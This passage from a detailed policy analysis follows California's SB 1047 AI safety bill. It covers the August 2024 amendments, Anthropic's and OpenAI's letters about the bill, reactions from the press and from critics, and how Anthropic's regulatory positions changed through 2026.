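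Dempsey had asked lawmakers to let GovOps only raise the thresholds, so that the law would cover fewer models as knowledge improved. The amended bill also let GovOps lower the operations threshold and publish guidance, and it expanded the Board of Frontier Models from five members to nine. The new seats were for specialists in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure, and for a second academic. The board had to approve GovOps's regulations and guidance before they took effect.

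Developers would still have had to consider state guidance, a duty Dempsey had complained about, but the guidance would have come from GovOps instead of the division. It was not binding, but a developer who disregarded it would have had to explain why in court. Abolishing the division therefore removed an institution and its fees but reduced the state's influence over safety practice less than the headlines implied. The fixed $100 million floor gave more protection to the start-ups Dempsey worried about.

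### Tests and audits

The July bill required a developer to have an SSP before training began. The SSP had to name specific tests and results that would give reasonable assurance of safety, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Dempsey objected that training can last several months and that nobody can list every test in advance. He compared SSPs to "wet clay" and warned that strict rules might lock the industry into poor methods.

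Lawmakers accepted Anthropic's point about timing. The final bill required the safety and security protocol (SSP) to identify a testing procedure, and the developer had to record the specific tests and results before release, "as and when reasonably possible". The record still had to let others repeat the tests, so the amendment postponed the reproducibility requirement without weakening it much.

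He also noticed that someone could read the July text as forbidding outside tests of a covered model until the model had been tested, because a developer had to assess the model before "using" it and testing is arguably a use. The final bill solved this by exempting any use exclusively for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

Anthropic had requested the same phrase as a minor correction, but the sentence that included it also extended one of the bill's main prohibitions, which Anthropic had not asked for. In July, the ban on models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm covered only commercial and public use. Lawmakers rewrote it to cover every use outside the new exemption. The final ban therefore applied even when a developer's own engineers used an unreleased model to write software.

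The audit requirements moved further from what the industry wanted, although Dempsey's letter does not mention audits. The idea came from the California State Assembly's privacy committee, which proposed third-party audits starting in 2028. One draft would have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release. The July 3 version replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, still starting in 2028. The final bill moved the start date up to January 1, 2026, and required developers to publish a redacted report. It gave GovOps until January 1, 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors, so companies might have had to pay for their first audits before those rules existed.

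### Deleted weights, tuned models and whistleblowers

The July bill let a court order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Dempsey called deletion extreme because it could destroy something that had taken enormous time and money to build. He instead proposed "full securing", which would require the developer to delete all but a minimal number of copies of the weights and store the rest under strict security.

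The final text mentions neither remedy. It allows injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so the Attorney General could perhaps still have asked for deletion, and the developer could have offered secure storage instead. The word Anthropic disliked was removed, but without the guarantee it wanted. The bill also still separately required developers to be able to shut their models down.

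The final bill set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million, while Anthropic's version set it at 10 percent of the original model's cost. The two thresholds are equal for a model that cost $100 million, but Anthropic's rises with the model's cost. For a $1 billion model, it would have been $100 million. A company that spent $50 million fine-tuning such a model, and used enough computing power, would have had a developer's full duties under the final bill but none under Anthropic's version.

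The new dollar figure also seems to have caused a drafting mistake. The bill required original developers to guard against dangerous "covered model derivatives", a term that includes some modified copies. For copies fine-tuned below the operations threshold, the final definition includes only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it would exclude a copy that someone had cheaply fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. That is an awkward gap in a bill about misuse, though a judge might have read the clause more sensibly.

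Dempsey had less success with the whistleblower rules. He wanted them to cover only false statements about an SSP and failures to follow it, because he feared that "spurious" complaints would expose intellectual property or disrupt companies. Lawmakers kept protection for employees who reported an unreasonable risk from any AI model, even one too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. But they required officials to redact confidential information before publishing a complaint, and they removed the Labor Commissioner's power to sue under the bill.

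Lawmakers also partly loosened the rules for contractors. The July text would have made every contractor and subcontractor of a developer run an anonymous reporting system, and Dempsey noted that this might include food vendors. The final version required only the developer to run one, and to open it to the staff of contractors working on its covered models. It still barred contractors from silencing or punishing employees who went to the state.

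Lawmakers rejected two of Anthropic's requests concerning routine burdens. Dempsey said that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would distract the people dealing with them, and that requiring computing providers to check their customers duplicated federal requirements. Lawmakers kept both the deadline and the checks, but added a clause that helped providers avoid collecting personal information they did not need.

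### Was it halfway?

In August, Amodei told the governor that the bill now seemed to Anthropic to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Lawmakers had adopted six of Anthropic's 18 requests, partly adopted seven and refused five. A simple count that treats each partial adoption as half gives 9.5 out of 18, which supports his description.

That count gives the pricing rule the same weight as control over the content of SSPs, which nobody involved would have done. It also depends on how one divides the requests. With Dempsey's list of items, the count rises to about nine out of fifteen, mainly because the refusal of free choice over content is no longer counted separately.

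The blogger TheZvi, who had answered objections to the bill at length, thought Anthropic got more than half of what it wanted. His heading for the subject in *AI #78* was "You got most of what you wanted. Your move." The removal of one penalty makes a good case for his view. Under the July bill, a developer could have faced an eight-figure fine for a defective document even if nobody was hurt, which was probably the most alarming part of the bill for a developer's lawyers.

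Anthropic did worse on the principle behind its letter. Dempsey mainly asked that the state not judge the substance of a safety plan until a catastrophe had occurred. The final bill still set a standard for plans and let the Attorney General go to court over them before any catastrophe. "Halfway" is a reasonable average of these two results, but it obscures how much better Anthropic fared on penalties than on standards.

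Amodei was also judging a slightly different text, because lawmakers amended the bill again the day after his letter. Calvin's overview, which covers the August 15 amendments, includes most of the changes described here. It does not mention the exemptions for evaluation and federal contracts or the earlier start for audits, so some of these may have come after Amodei wrote.

### How much came from Anthropic

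TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quoted Wiener's August 15 statement, in which he called Anthropic "a world leader on both innovation and safety" and said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from it. The statement is the best direct evidence of the company's influence. It also served Wiener's interests, because it showed that a leading AI company had helped edit a bill that critics said would drive such companies out of business or out of California.

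Calvin's overview, written for the same occasion, credits "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders" in general without naming Anthropic, and gives a source for only some of the changes. According to the overview, startups and larger companies had complained about the pricing rule, and unnamed stakeholders had worried about the overhead of a new regulator and premature enforcement. Calvin presented the $10 million floor for fine-tuning as protection for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to adapt. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) attributed the amendments to "Anthropic and others".

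Dempsey proposed GovOps as the body to adjust the thresholds, a $10 million figure for fine-tuning, and redacted public SSPs with a copy kept for five years. All three were in the final bill within six weeks, although the five years ran from the end of a model's availability. Calvin's reason for moving the test details, that developers can't always specify tests upfront, is close to Dempsey's. So many detailed matches are hard to attribute to chance, but other people may have made the same suggestions in private, and GovOps was an obvious choice because the division would have been part of it anyway.

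Anthropic influenced the clause on SSP quality less than it appears, and can claim at most to have strengthened an idea that was in the bill before its letter. The July 3 bill already required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that compared a developer's SSP with those of similar companies, but California's Judicial Council could have ignored the draft. The amendments moved the comparison into the statute, where courts had to treat it as relevant.

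Lawmakers also made changes that Dempsey had not requested. They enlarged the board, set binding rules for auditors, added penalties for auditors who lie and placed CalCompute at the University of California. They also narrowed the exception for publicly available information. In July this exception covered anything accessible from another source, but the final bill limited it to what an ordinary person could reasonably find. Calvin explained that the exception would no longer exempt a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a usable weapon.

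The requirement to publish SSPs has proved the most durable of the August changes. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced in 2025 that the legislature had passed SB 53, a successor bill that also requires the largest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols.

### Too weak, or barely changed

Much of the press treated the amendments as a retreat. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that some people believed the changes weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, agreed that its chances had improved. ITPro ran a harsher headline, *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's*, and reported that some experts were upset at amendments made "under the direction of tech companies".

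People who wanted strong regulation had mixed feelings about the changes. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, said that Anthropic's recommendations had loosened legal liability but that the bill's framework was intact. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus regretted that developers now had to take only reasonable care ("None of that is to the good"), but he still wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

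Opponents, by contrast, complained that the amendments did too little. Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed them as "window dressing" that did not address the real criticisms, according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, his firm had argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment in AI and weaken the country's position as the global leader in technology (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). According to SC Media, the firm also said that many start-ups already raised enough money to cross the $100 million threshold.

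Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the changes looked "more about optics than substance". He thought they might appease a couple of leading companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. His criticism is more precise than Casado's, and the bill's text partly supports it. The fine-tuning floor exempted people who adapt a published model on a modest budget. But developers who published a covered model's weights would still have had to take reasonable care over what others might turn it into, even though they couldn't recall the copies. Having fewer fines and a different agency did little for critics who were mainly worried about that duty.

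Another opponent, Dane Grace, a manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, asked who would decide what counts as reasonable care, and suggested to SC Media that it might be a government board. Under the final bill, a court would decide, and it could consider GovOps's guidance but did not have to follow it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill since its introduction, objected more broadly in *SB 1047 is Amended* that nobody had yet met the burden of proving that the bill's costs were necessary.

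Casado's phrase "window dressing" makes more sense as a judgment on the whole idea of the bill than as a description of the August amendments. In the hypothetical case above, the amendments removed a possible $20 million penalty for a company that had hurt nobody, and Marcus would hardly have regretted a cosmetic change. The amendments rewrote several of the bill's rules and softened the consequences of breaking them, but developers of the largest models still had a legal duty to prevent catastrophes that other people might cause with those models. Casado's firm wanted to remove that duty, which Anthropic had argued for in July.

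## Anthropic's August letter to the governor

In July, Anthropic told California lawmakers that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". Four weeks later, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". In the letter (Anthropic, 2024), he listed three benefits and several concerns, then explained more generally how he thought governments should regulate frontier AI.

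### What Amodei liked in the amended bill

Amodei was most confident in the value of requiring every developer to have an SSP and be honest with the public about it, which he called "a major improvement, with very little downside". He added that the company would decide the details of its SSP. This fits Anthropic's July proposal better than the amended bill, which set nine requirements for the document.

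He also expected that a clearer standard of care would deter harm. Like Dempsey in his laptop comparison, he argued that AI developers can do a lot to prevent misuse by others. In his reading, the bill clarified that these companies might share responsibility for foreseeable harms, and it tied their liability to the quality of their SSPs. That effect would have been indirect in private lawsuits, because only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the bill's safety duties. Victims of a catastrophe would have brought ordinary negligence suits, in which a judge could have used the bill's list of factors but might not have.

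Amodei's remaining argument was that the bill would encourage safety research. Dempsey had treated the immaturity of AI safety mainly as a reason for the state to hold back. Amodei agreed that it was a reason not to write detailed rules too early, but he also saw it as a reason to support the bill. If nobody yet knows how to make these models safe, he reasoned, it is useful to push companies to find out, instead of spending only on making models more powerful. A company that knew a court might examine its SSP would have a reason to work out which risks were foreseeable and have safeguards ready in time.

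### What still worried him

Amodei's first concern was that state guidance might become compulsory through the audits. GovOps's guidance on SSPs was not binding, but its rules for auditors were. Developers did not have to adopt their auditors' recommendations, but auditors had to check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care.

If GovOps recommended a particular test for biological weapons risk and instructed auditors in its rules to look for it, a developer that thought the test worthless could still skip it. Its auditor might then report that the company had not taken reasonable care, and the Attorney General could use the report in court. Amodei did not give an example like this, and his best understanding was that the arrangement would not lead to unnecessary enforcement. He thought it could produce clear standards and a working audit industry if officials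 ran it well, but that audits might become less focused on safety if officials ran it badly.

Amodei also called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach", though he thought pre-harm enforcement was now much narrower. The amendments had narrowed the use of fines before harm but widened the power to seek injunctions, a change he did not mention. His other complaints repeated July requests that lawmakers had not fully met. They concerned customer checks by computing providers, the deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that he thought were open to abuse.

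He thought all these burdens would probably be manageable "if the executive branch takes a judicious approach to implementation". He urged the state to concentrate on catastrophic risks and not to use the bill for unrelated goals. Newsom could have ensured only part of this, because GovOps answers to the governor but California elects its Attorney General separately. Newsom's last term was also due to end in January 2027, just as GovOps would have gained its power over the computing thresholds.

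### A favorable judgment without a request

Amodei wrote that he hoped to inform Newsom's decision, but he did not ask the governor to sign the bill. He also gave no figures, so "likely" could mean 55 percent or 90 percent.

A law of this kind might not have to achieve much to justify its cost. As a rough illustration, if it cost developers $100 million a year and the catastrophe it aimed to prevent would cost $100 billion, it would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of that catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Amodei thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years and that companies like his could bear the compliance burden. Someone with those beliefs would probably see that reduction as easy to achieve.

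His hesitation therefore probably had less to do with compliance costs than with the risk that a bad law would make later, better laws harder to pass. He warned that one of the worst things that could happen to the field was for people to associate catastrophic risk with "burdensome or illogical rules".

### Support, endorsement or neither

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, posted the letter online with the comment that it "isn't an endorsement but rather a view of the costs and benefits". McKay's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill* quoted the comment, but its headline went a little further than Clark had. Nidumolu's Reuters report, *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, kept to Amodei's wording. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) opened with a stronger claim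 than its headline, reporting that Anthropic had "announced its support", though with reservations.

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both treated the letter as support for the bill. The blogger TheZvi collected their reactions in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, praised Anthropic for explaining the bill's importance, urgency and feasibility. The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the letter might decide the bill's fate, because predicting disaster for the industry was hard when a leading developer said it could cope. One opponent called for a boycott of Anthropic in a post with more than 600,000 views, and the investor Garry Tan warned that the company's customers would notice its attitude to progress.

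Amodei's letter didn't recommend whether the bill should become law. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, xAI, hedged about as much as Amodei but did make a recommendation. On August 26 he called the bill "a tough call" but wrote that California "should probably pass" it. "Support" is a fair loose description of Amodei's view, but "endorsement" implies a recommendation.

A year later, in September 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it "is endorsing SB 53", Wiener's successor to SB 1047, and encouraged California to pass it. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to endorse the bill.

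Some of SB 1047's supporters thought the company had been slow and lukewarm. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten post that drew on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill, that Anthropic "dithered on an earlier version" before coming out in support. The letter arrived only a week before the Assembly vote. But the delay also gave Anthropic its influence, because it would have had little left to bargain with in August if it had backed the bill unconditionally in July.

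TheZvi thanked Amodei for the letter and thought its details would have suited a full endorsement. He estimated that lawmakers had given Anthropic at least 75 percent of what it wanted, weighted by importance. He was baffled that a company expecting very powerful and dangerous AI soon was so afraid of enforcement before any harm occurred, and he described its position as relying purely on deterrence until something went horribly wrong. That description overstates the July proposal's reliance on deterrence, since the proposal would have let the state act against an imminent catastrophe. However, the state may have very little time to act if it must wait until the danger is imminent.

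Amodei also wrote only about people misusing AI, particularly for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Dempsey had warned in July that models might act destructively on their own, which worries many safety advocates at least as much as misuse does.

Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported that 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in September backing SB 1047. This was stronger support than any of their employers had given the bill, except Musk's. Of the signatories, 37 worked for companies that opposed it: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah also signed, though his company had only assessed the bill. Other signatories included Jan Leike, a former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had publicly criticized OpenAI after leaving it.

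The employees' letter is good evidence that some people inside AI companies shared outsiders' concern about catastrophic risk. It is weaker evidence of what AI workers in general thought, because its 37 signers were self-selected and made up a small fraction of the staff of three large companies. But some colleagues who agreed with them may have feared the consequences of signing.

### Rules that can change

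The second half of Amodei's letter sets out a dilemma. AI was advancing so fast that some rules were urgently needed, but for the same reason the methods for reducing its risks were changing too quickly to write into law. He thought this explained much of the disagreement among experts over SB 1047. His answer was regulation that could adapt, and he suggested three ways to achieve it:

- outside auditors
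- rules that give companies incentives without telling them what to do
- rules that require a company to have a safety process without specifying its contents

He therefore presents auditors in his letter both as a solution and, under GovOps, as a concern. These positions are compatible if the problem is who writes the auditors' instructions.

Amodei wanted any regulation to have three elements. Companies should be open about their safety and security practices, so that the public could check whether they followed their plans. They should also have incentives to make those plans effective, because otherwise a company could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. Finally, the law should minimize collateral damage. He suggested creating the incentives through stronger liability, private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes, or regulation of insurance. This list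 was broader than Dempsey's, which had relied on liability, and the mention of insurance at least pointed toward a way to deal with companies too poor to pay for a disaster.

Amodei blamed part of the opposition to SB 1047 on its supporters, who in his view had underestimated collateral damage until very late. TheZvi instead blamed a well-funded disinformation campaign by Andreessen Horowitz and others, most of whom, he thought, would have opposed any bill. Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed after the August amendments, which partly supports his view. But Anthropic changed its position after the same amendments, so at least one skeptic responded to improvements in the bill.

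### Anthropic's explanations after the veto

On October 31, 2024, a month after Newsom's veto, Anthropic published a fuller version of the theory in *The case for targeted regulation*. The company urged governments to act within eighteen months and wrote that it had been "positive" about SB 1047 overall. It considered the bill imperfect and said it had not won over enough stakeholders.

The essay's three elements closely match those in the August letter, with "simplicity and focus" in place of minimal collateral damage. But the essay is more open to the state judging safety plans. As possible incentives, it suggests that regulators could name the threats a plan must address or "simply specify the standards" it must meet. It also suggests holding companies accountable for plans that are obviously worse than the best ones. Anthropic said it was unsure which mechanism was right. In July, Dempsey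 had asked lawmakers to rule out state standards for a plan's contents, but by October the company listed them as a reasonable option.

Amodei explained his reasoning at more length in a November interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said Anthropic had felt "quite positively about the bill by the end" and was the only AI company to have taken a positive view "in a very detailed way". He also made a stronger case for binding rules than he had to Newsom. He argued that the public may still face the danger if three companies out of five are careful and two are not, and that without oversight nobody can rely on companies to keep voluntary promises.

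He feared that under a bad law, companies would hire lawyers, fill out forms and run tests on models that were clearly harmless. After about six months, people would conclude that the risks were nonsense, and the result would be a "durable consensus against regulation". He offered no example to support this political prediction. It explains how he could believe that the danger was serious and the bill worthwhile, yet decline to campaign for it. He wanted reasonable supporters and opponents to negotiate something better, and said he would be worried if nothing had happened by the end of 2025.

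### From disclosure to the power to block releases

In the August letter, Amodei suggested that detailed, prescriptive rules might make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". The earliest date on that estimate was August 2026. He said such rules often work in mature industries such as aerospace and cars.

In 2025, Anthropic still preferred disclosure. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", a harsher description of SB 1047 than Amodei had given Newsom when he called SSPs "flexible policies". SB 53 fined companies for breaking their published commitments, but Anthropic's summary of the bill includes no penalty for making weak ones. By Amodei's 2024 test, the bill therefore lacked one of the three essential elements. Anthropic endorsed it anyway,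 after declining to endorse SB 1047, which had stronger incentives but more collateral damage. Political realism after the veto may partly explain this, but the choice also suggests that Anthropic gave collateral damage the most weight.

The change came in June 2026, 22 months after the letter, when Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. Outside experts would have to test the most powerful models, and the government could block a dangerous release. Anthropic (2026) published an accompanying detailed framework that covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, but only at companies with large AI revenues or research budgets.

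| Subject | Anthropic in August 2024 | Anthropic in September 2025 | Anthropic in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State action before harm | Feared overreach through injunctions | Supported fines for breaking published commitments | Proposed options including fines, bans on new releases and limits on models already in use |
| Outside review | Feared that poor state rules might misdirect audits | Did not request it | Wanted it to be compulsory within six months of a law's enactment |
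| Incident reports | Called the notice period too short | Supported 15 days | Proposed 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Called the protections too broad | Supported protection for reports of violations and catastrophic dangers | Proposed protection for anyone reporting in good faith |
| Changes to the rules | Worried about GovOps's powers | Wanted regulators to be able to update rules | Proposed a yearly review of which developers the law covers |

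Anthropic reversed itself most clearly on the role of the courts. In 2024, Amodei saw a risk of overreach in the Attorney General's power to ask a judge for an injunction, but in 2026 Anthropic listed requiring the regulator to go to court as a possible safeguard against overreach. The 2026 framework does suggest limiting the regulator to a few specific violations, whereas California's Attorney General could have enforced all of SB 1047. But one of those violations is deploying a model that an assessment has found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe, which is close to what SB 1047 banned.

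Amodei's timing was therefore about right, but he had expected prescriptive rules to become suitable as best practices matured, and it was not clear that they had. In 2026, Anthropic still described the evaluation of frontier AI as a young discipline and acknowledged that no mature system of independent evaluators existed. However, Amodei now considered the danger proven, above all by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. Greater danger can justify rules that would have been premature before. But an agency that had started work under a 2024 law would have had time to learn how to test models before the need became urgent.

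In a footnote to the 2026 essay, Amodei recalled having "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. He cited Anthropic's experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, where a fixed list of requirements could lead the company to put 95 percent of its compliance effort into things that mattered little while missing some of the largest risks.

The essay also gives a simpler history than the letters do. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had concluded that "the right approach at that time was transparency". That fits Anthropic's support for SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2024 he had told Newsom that transparency alone was not enough.

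## OpenAI's letter against the bill and the replies to it

On August 21, the day Amodei wrote to Newsom, Jason Kwon told Senator Wiener in a letter that OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic had negotiated over the bill's individual provisions, but OpenAI (2024) asked for no amendments. Kwon's main objection was that California was the wrong government to regulate frontier AI, whatever its rules required. OpenAI wanted the public to read this argument too, since it emailed the letter to PYMNTS, which published *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

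### Why Kwon wanted Washington to regulate

Kwon's first argument was about national security. SB 1047 dealt with risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which he thought federal bodies should manage. He named several, including the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department. In his view, they had the knowledge to handle a crisis and its international consequences.

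Kwon's argument would have been stronger with an example. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model could help a chemist with one difficult step in making a nerve agent. To judge how much that matters, an official needs to know where people who try to make such weapons usually fail, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. A federal agency can ask people with security clearances and warn allied countries. California's Attorney General could hire consultants but would have no right to see the intelligence. Much the same is true of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which foreign governments sometimes carry out.

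Kwon also warned that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts and "dilute the already limited expertise across agencies". The August amendments had weakened this point by removing the Frontier Model Division, which would have needed its own staff. But the enlarged Board of Frontier Models reserved seats for the kinds of specialists Kwon meant. A nine-member board in one state would hardly have reduced the federal government's supply of experts, though similar boards in twenty states might have.

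His third argument was that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, while federal policy would help the United States lead the world in setting standards. He did not explain how a patchwork does harm. A possible explanation is that a developer trains one model and offers it across the country. If two states require different tests, the developer must run both or withhold the model from one of the states. The strictest state then sets the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there.

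Finally, Kwon wrote that the choice between open and closed models involves investment rules and export controls, which federal authorities handle. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to both America's allies and its rivals, so whether the country should want this is partly a question of foreign policy. SB 1047 would have influenced the answer by placing a duty of care on developers who published weights. Kwon cited a Washington Post article in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the United States might share AI technology with allies and developing countries.

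The argument about expertise is the best of the four, but it assumes the state would have done most of the evaluation. Under SB 1047, developers would have written their own plans and run their own tests, and private auditors would have checked them. California's officials would have needed weapons expertise mainly to write guidance and bring cases, and courts could have heard from expert witnesses.

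Some people with the national security experience Kwon valued also disagreed with him. Wiener's supporters included Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs. Shanahan praised the bill for dealing with these dangers "at the state level". The two endorsements make it harder to claim that national security rules out a state law, though they don't show that California could have handled these dangers well.

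### The work he left to the states

Kwon suggested that states write targeted laws on problems such as hiring bias and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). He also wanted them to help build data centers and power plants, and offered OpenAI's help to lawmakers working on such measures.

This division makes sense on national security grounds, since a biased hiring program doesn't threaten national security. The risk of conflicting state laws justifies it less well, because companies sell hiring software across the country too, and a patchwork of state rules would burden its makers as Kwon feared it would burden developers of frontier models. His case for the division therefore depends mostly on his national security argument.

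He ended by comparing AI with the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mainly regulates. The comparison is only partly right. For most of the telephone's history, federal regulators oversaw calls between states and state commissions oversaw local service. As for the internet, Wiener had pointed out ten days earlier that California had passed its own data privacy and net neutrality laws because Congress had not.

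OpenAI has continued to support the kind of state law that Kwon described. In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a California bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. But the company has also accepted state laws on frontier safety, including the Illinois law it supported that year. When a watchdog group accused it of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws" and didn't dispute California's right to make them.

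### What Kwon conceded and what he left out

Kwon gave up more ground than his "oppose" label suggests:

- He supported the intent behind "some of its provisions", above all the focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely.
- He repeated later that OpenAI supported this goal.
- He treated weapons-related risks as serious enough to concern the country's security agencies, and did not call them speculative.
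- He thanked Wiener's staff for engaging with OpenAI over several months.

He did not discuss whether developers could carry out the tests that SB 1047 required, what compliance would cost or how the liability rules would work. He did not mention reasonable care, fines or injunctions. He also did not mention audits, whistleblowers, the shutdown requirement or the deadline for reporting incidents, although Anthropic had complained about several of these.

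Other opponents were more specific than Kwon. In its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the technology trade association NetChoice objected to using average cloud prices to decide which models the law covered. It argued that buyers of computing negotiate their own prices and discounts, so nobody could reliably work out an average. Lawmakers could have answered that criticism by rewriting a sentence. Kwon predicted that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, but he offered no criticism that lawmakers could address in this way. He didn't estimate the burden or explain where it would come from, so Wiener had no way to check the prediction.

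Kwon may have had tactical reasons for not proposing amendments or objecting to the tests. If OpenAI had proposed amendments, it would have implied that some version of the bill was acceptable, and Wiener might have adopted them. Objecting to the tests would have been awkward because OpenAI had promised the White House it would conduct safety evaluations. Neither motive appears in the letter, and Kwon may simply have thought the question of which government should regulate came first.

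### Mistakes about federal action

Some of Kwon's claims about Washington are wrong or misleading. The clearest mistake is his statement that OpenAI "signed on" to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, which he said "included a series of voluntary commitments". Executive orders are instructions from the president to federal agencies, and companies don't sign them. OpenAI had made its voluntary commitments to the White House earlier, in July 2023. The part of the order that dealt directly with developers of the largest models required them to report to the government.

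Kwon correctly wrote elsewhere in the letter that the White House secured the commitments in July and issued the order afterward, so the mistake was probably careless drafting. Still, it makes federal oversight sound firmer than it was, as if OpenAI had accepted binding terms from the president. The company could have broken its promises without violating the order, and a later president could revoke the order, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

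He also wrote that members of Congress had presented bills "to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that OpenAI supported. He said the Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, the CREATE AI Act would have widened access to research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would have trained workers and students. He did not describe any of them as requiring developers to test models or keep dangerous ones off the market, so none was a federal substitute for SB 1047, though all three might have been good laws.

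On a smaller point, Kwon wrote that Nancy Pelosi and other Californians in Congress had warned about the bill and that "they" had urged Newsom to veto it. House Science Committee Democrats recorded that eight House members signed the August 15 letter asking for a veto, but Pelosi was not among them. She did oppose the bill, and *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that she called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

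### Lofgren's different case against the bill

Kwon relied most on Zoe Lofgren's letter of August 7. He accurately quoted her on the "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. But most of her reasons for opposing SB 1047, which House Science Committee Democrats published, were different from his.

| Subject | Lofgren, August 7 | Kwon, August 21 |
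|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty risks | Found little scientific evidence for them | Treated them as national security matters |
| Safety tests | Thought the science was "still in its infancy" | Did not discuss them |
| Liability for misuse by others | Expected it to stop developers from publishing models | Did not discuss it |
| Shutdown requirement | Expected it to scare off businesses that build on AI models | Did not discuss it |
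| State or federal law | Did not argue that only Congress should act | Made this his main argument |
| Parts of the bill worth keeping | Whistleblower protections and CalCompute | Named no specific provision |

Lofgren thought lawmakers should focus on harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. She worried in particular about the bill's effect on open models, because small companies can use advanced models only when bigger companies publish them. The federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration had recently advised the government to monitor such models but not yet to restrict them. She asked California's lawmakers to put the bill aside for further study.

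Lofgren's views are hard to reconcile with Kwon's. Strong evidence that AI models could help cause mass casualties would support his case for giving the problem to the National Security Council, but it would undercut much of her complaint about "hypothetical" risks. Kwon didn't claim to share all of her reasons for opposing the bill, but he quoted her without mentioning that she doubted the danger on which his main argument depended.

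The veto letter that Kwon cited had the same emphasis. According to GovTech, the eight members wrote that methods for understanding and regulating AI were still in their infancy, and they criticized the bill's focus on extreme risks. Lofgren did make Kwon's argument, but only more than a month after he quoted her, when she said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the federal government should handle the issue.

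Her August 7 letter was also out of date when Kwon used it, because the Appropriations Committee had amended the bill eight days after she wrote. This matters less because she and her colleagues were still dissatisfied with the amended bill.

Wiener (2024) had already answered her in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He denied that the bill concentrated on far-fetched dangers and listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, on subjects including discrimination and deepfakes. He explained that California usually addresses such problems in separate bills, while Congress often combines them. He also corrected her on the shutdown requirement, which applied only to models still in the developer's possession, and replied that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass anything.

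### Did Kwon criticize a single provision?

Wiener replied to OpenAI on the day of its letter. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said it was notable that the company "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill".

Taken literally, this is false, because Kwon specifically objected to provisions that gave the Attorney General responsibility for enforcement and created the Board of Frontier Models. A company can reasonably care a great deal about who will enforce a law against it.

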